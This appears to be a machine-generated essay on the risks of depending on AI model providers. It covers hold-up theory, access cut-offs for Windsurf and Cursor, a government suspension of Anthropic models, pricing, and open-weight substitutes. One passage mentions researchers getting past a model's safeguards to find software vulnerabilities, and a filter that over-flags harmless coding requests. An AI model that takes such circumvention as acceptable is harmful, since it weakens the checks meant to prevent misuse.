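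*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) illustrates the problem with the example of a printing press. The owner installs it for a publisher that has agreed to pay $5,500 a day, which just covers the owner's costs. The next-best customer would pay only $3,500. Once the press is in place, the publisher can cut its offer to slightly more than $3,500, and the owner still does better to accept than to switch customers. An owner who expected this would not install the press.

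In that example the buyer takes advantage of the supplier, while Anthropic's customers fear the reverse. Klein (1988), in *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership*, later traced the danger to investments specific to one trading partner. Adapting prompts, tests and tools to Claude is such an investment, though buying tokens is not. Lindy, for example, had to rewrite its prompts before it could replace Claude with DeepSeek's model.

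Klein and colleagues explain that a firm can protect itself by making or owning what it would otherwise buy, or by signing a contract. Courts enforce written contracts, while unwritten ones depend on customers taking future business away from a supplier that abuses its position. The July backlash was partly an attempt to do that, and it may have had some effect, since Anthropic relaxed its data retention rule in September.

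### What happened when Amazon competed with its sellers

A supplier can hurt its customers by entering their market, even if it doesn't change its terms. Amazon is a well-studied case because it runs a marketplace for other sellers and also sells there itself. *Competing with Complementors* (2018), by the economists Feng Zhu and Qihong Liu, tracked more than 160,000 products sold by outside sellers and found that Amazon had started selling about 3% of them within ten months.

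Amazon tended to pick popular, well-rated products and avoid those that took sellers more effort to build up. Zhu and Liu also matched the products Amazon began selling with similar ones it had left alone. Amazon's entry lowered shipping costs for shoppers and discouraged the affected sellers from expanding on the site. Matching can't rule out every other difference between the two groups, so the evidence on these effects is weaker than the evidence on which products Amazon chose.

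The comparison with Anthropic is limited because Amazon can often enter a market by ordering the same product from a manufacturer, while Anthropic had to develop Claude for Legal. Still, the study suggests that successful startups have more to fear from their supplier, and that having a product that is hard to build offers some protection.

In July, Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, made a stronger accusation. He wrote that closed providers gain "immense leverage" over customers who connect models to their internal information. He said the providers see that information, learn from it and have a history of going after their most successful customers. *Mistral CEO* (Stan, 2026) points out that Mensch gave no evidence that providers use customers' information to choose their targets. The Amazon study doesn't provide any either, because anyone can see which products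 on Amazon are popular. Mensch also has a commercial interest in the argument, since he proposed that companies use open models and train them on their own data, and Mistral sells products for doing so.

### When the supplier withdraws access

Mensch's example was Windsurf, a coding tool that competed with Claude Code. In June 2025, days after news leaked that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for a reported $3 billion, Anthropic cut off nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to the Claude 3.x models. Windsurf had less than a week's notice, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). Windsurf said it had been willing to pay for the capacity.

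Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" and also cited limited computing power. *Gemini 2.5 Pro June update now available in preview* reports that Windsurf found some capacity for the older models at other hosts, but not for the new Claude 4 models. Windsurf users with their own Anthropic accounts could still use Claude. OpenAI's planned purchase of Windsurf, which had led to the loss of access, fell through the following month.

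OpenAI made a similar decision about Cursor after SpaceX, which also owns the model developer xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of the company in August 2026. On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would wind down its supply contract, with a proposed shut-off date of 12 November, and would not give Cursor any future models. The contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI said Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before, so it could not trust SpaceX to keep to its terms.

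Cursor was in a better position than Windsurf had been. It had 76 days' notice, the most the contract allowed, and every plan already offered Grok 4.5, a model Cursor had released with SpaceX's AI division in July. People could also keep using OpenAI's models in Cursor with their own API keys, though some of Cursor's most convenient features depend on Cursor's own access to those models (Popular AI, 2026, *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off*).

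In both cases, a rival model developer was buying the company that lost access. Competing with the supplier's product was not the reason on its own, since Windsurf competed with Claude Code before the takeover news, and Anthropic went on selling to Cursor. This matters to founders who hope to sell their companies, because model developers are among the most likely buyers, and a startup that sells to one could lose access to another's models.

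### When a government withdraws access

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied both inside and outside the United States, covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and did not explain the security concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

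The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable returned the next day, first on Anthropic's own services and later through the big cloud providers. Its new safety filter flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often, so a company that used Fable for debugging had to test it again.

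The immediate damage was limited because customers had had only three days to build on Fable, and every other Claude model stayed available. A similar order against a model that customers had used for a year would do much more damage, especially to companies outside the United States. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to establish their users' nationality. A French company would lose access under another such order, while an American company that could prove who its users were might keep it.

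Some observers thought the government was punishing Anthropic. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, Kahn (2026) notes that President Trump had already ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models after a dispute over how the Pentagon could use them. If the government acted because of its poor relations with Anthropic, customers could reduce the risk by choosing another American supplier. But the technology analyst Evans (2026) reports that OpenAI's new model was also under some kind of restriction in early July, and concludes that access to the best American models depended on the whim of whoever had the most influence in the White House that week.

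### Retired models, higher prices and changes in quality

A developer can also retire a closed model that its customers still want. Their requests then fail until they switch to another model, and they have to retest their products on it.

The software company Strike48 had standardised on particular Claude models. Its co-founder Tim Leehealey said that Anthropic discontinued them and raised prices on older models so much that Strike48 was paying $30,000 a day for a time. Leehealey didn't name the models or give dates, so it is unclear how much of the bill came from higher prices rather than heavier use. Anthropic's price cuts in 2026 applied mostly to new models, so a customer that stays on an old one may not benefit.

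Quality can be even harder to check than price. Lewis Liu runs a startup whose AI agents reproduce the knowledge of professional workers. In *Claude was the nice guy of AI*, he describes customers complaining in the spring that the agents had become slow and inconsistent. The startup found long delays and outages at Anthropic, and its engineers thought Claude's answers had got worse even though the model was supposed to be the same. Liu gives no measurements of the decline in the answers. The delays are easier to believe, since Anthropic was short of computing power at the time. A company that runs its own copy of an open-weight model can at least be sure that nobody else has changed it.

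### Whether the problem is Anthropic or closed models in general

Liu's startup responded by adding two closed models, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini, and by redesigning its systems so that it could change provider at any time. Spellbook also moved work to a closed provider, OpenAI. These choices suggest that neither company distrusted all closed models.

Some of the distrust was clearly about Anthropic in particular. Liu describes a bank's technology chief who was terrified that Claude would "devour all of us", and a friend who took a job at OpenAI because "you know where they stand". Both complained that Anthropic didn't live up to its ethical reputation, which few people would say about a company that had no such reputation. These are anecdotes from one founder's acquaintances, and Liu's own company had practical reasons for adding suppliers.

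Ashish Nagar, chief executive of LevelAI, said the industry was realising that model providers are "competitors, not utilities", and that companies should make every model replaceable instead of looking for a more trustworthy lab. OpenAI's treatment of Cursor supports his view. A startup that leaves Anthropic for OpenAI may prefer its new supplier, but that supplier has the same power over it.

### Contracts, second suppliers and European law

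A negotiated contract gave Cursor about eleven weeks to prepare, while Windsurf had less than a week. Customers can also ask for fixed prices, guaranteed capacity and the right to keep using a model for a set period, though no contract can require a supplier to ignore a government order. Large customers may get these terms, but small startups usually have to accept the standard ones.

Using several suppliers protects a company against the decisions of any one of them. It offers less protection against the US government's decisions if all the suppliers are American, as Evans's observation about OpenAI shows. A company can also come to depend on the tools that choose between models. In October, Google launched an agent that picks either Gemini or Claude for each job. Patience argues that whoever makes that choice for a business owns the relationship with it. Even an independent marketplace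 can be sold. The payments company Stripe agreed in August to buy OpenRouter, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

The EU's Data Act gives European customers some legal protection. Since September 2025 it has required cloud providers to let customers leave and take their data with them, and from January 2027 it bans charges for switching. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, points out that these rules don't protect customers whose provider stops supplying them, so the Act would not have made OpenAI keep supplying Cursor.

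The act also does little about the main difficulty of changing models. A company can easily export its files, but it has to rework prompts that were fitted to Claude.

### How an unused substitute holds prices down

The best protection is a substitute that the company has already tested on its own work. A supplier can raise a customer's bill only until leaving becomes the cheaper choice. The limit is roughly this:

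**Highest monthly bill = monthly cost of the substitute + cost of moving ÷ months allowed to recover it**

The cost of the substitute should include any extra checking it needs. In the illustrative example below, a company pays $50,000 a month for a closed model and wants to recover the cost of switching within a year.

| | No preparation | Substitute already tested |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly cost of the substitute | $45,000 | $45,000 |
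| Remaining cost of moving | $360,000 | $60,000 |
| Cost of moving, spread over 12 months | $30,000 | $5,000 |
| Highest monthly bill before leaving pays | $75,000 | $50,000 |

A company that pays a closed provider $600,000 a year would accept a price rise of up to 50% if it had not prepared to switch. Once it has spent $300,000 preparing a substitute, any rise would make leaving worthwhile, even though the substitute has not yet handled a customer's request. The preparation is expensive relative to the company's annual bill, and makes more sense for a company whose bill is ten times as large.

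Smaller customers can benefit without doing this work, because a developer sets one list price for everyone and has to consider the customers most able to leave. But it can still give bigger discounts to customers who negotiate.

An open-weight substitute limits what a closed provider can charge only for work the substitute can do. If it handles email well but fails at complicated mergers, it doesn't limit what the provider can charge for the mergers. Test results go out of date, but a customer could check whether the substitute still works by sending it a few per cent of live requests.

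### Whether open-weight suppliers are more reliable

A company that has downloaded GLM-5.2 can keep running it even if Z.ai closes or stops releasing open models. If it rents the model instead, it can switch hosts if its current one raises prices or drops the model. It therefore faces much less risk of losing a model overnight or having nowhere else to get it, the two problems that hurt Windsurf and Fable's users.

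But a model that never changes falls further behind newer ones. Most companies will want the next version, and the developer doesn't have to release that version's weights. A September ranking reproduced by Mozilla has a separate category for models whose developers have promised the weights but not released them. A customer that plans around one of these models is relying on the developer's promise, as it would with a closed provider.

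Developers can also change their release policy from one model to the next. Meta, which released Llama openly, put out a closed model called Muse Wonder in October and published the weights of a different one, Muse Spark Open, three days later. Patience notes that Meta earns no money directly from either. Customers therefore can't count on sales to keep Meta releasing free models. Nvidia has a more dependable reason to publish models, because companies that run them need chips.

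Licences are another risk. A developer generally can't revoke a permissive licence for a version people already have, but it can release the next version under stricter terms. For example, a hosting firm that owes Moonshot a share of its Kimi K3 revenue could pass that cost on to a startup that never signed a contract with Moonshot.

Chinese developers' access to computing power also depends on US policy. Since 19 November, a US rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to that computing power entirely, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times. The rule doesn't affect weights that companies have already downloaded, but they could wait much longer for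 a replacement while closed American models keep improving.

The accusations of distillation against Moonshot create a similar uncertainty. A crackdown on distillation would slow the company down if it relies on the practice, but would make little difference otherwise. Customers can't tell whether the accusations are true, so they can't know how good the next Kimi will be or when it will arrive.

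Customers have more suppliers of open models to choose from than they did in the summer. Capelouto (2026), in *The West's open-source AI race kicks into high gear*, reports that several Western companies released open models within a week around the start of October. Meta calls Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model so far. A customer only needs one good developer to keep publishing weights, although moving from Kimi to Muse would take the same kind of testing as moving from Claude to Kimi.

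### The case for staying with a closed provider

For many companies, the risks of using a closed model are smaller than the trouble of avoiding one. Of the three withdrawals, only the June shutdown affected ordinary customers, and it lasted 19 days. If a company expects one such interruption every two years and would lose $50,000 each time, preventing them is worth at most $25,000 a year, far less than a good engineer costs.

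Closed models are also still better at some expensive work. Even Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source software, reports that Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 points on a test of expert professional work. On the usual interpretation of such scores, a judge would prefer Fable's answer to Kimi's about 63% of the time. The gap was wider on a test of finding several facts hidden in a million tokens of text, where Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89% and DeepSeek's V4-Pro found 41%. A law firm with a huge case file might reasonably pay a great deal for that difference.

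Running an open model brings its own problems. In Mozilla's survey of developers, open models were 12 percentage points less likely than closed ones to reach production. More respondents mentioned problems with infrastructure costs (27%), security, privacy or compliance (26%), and maintenance (24%) than with the models' performance (17%). Hosting firms take over much of this work, but then the customer depends on a supplier again.

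Along with the model, closed providers commonly offer an outside audit of their security controls, contracts that meet American health privacy law, and zero data retention. Retention terms can change, as Fable's customers discovered in June. A hospital that downloads an open-weight model has to arrange the equivalent protections itself or find a host that provides them.

Customers also have a legal reason to stay with Anthropic. Since January 2024, it has promised in its commercial terms to defend business customers against copyright claims over their authorised use of Claude and its output. Developers of free models usually don't promise this, because their licences disclaim responsibility for what the models do. If such a model copies somebody's text into a customer's advertisement, the customer may have to pay for its own defence.
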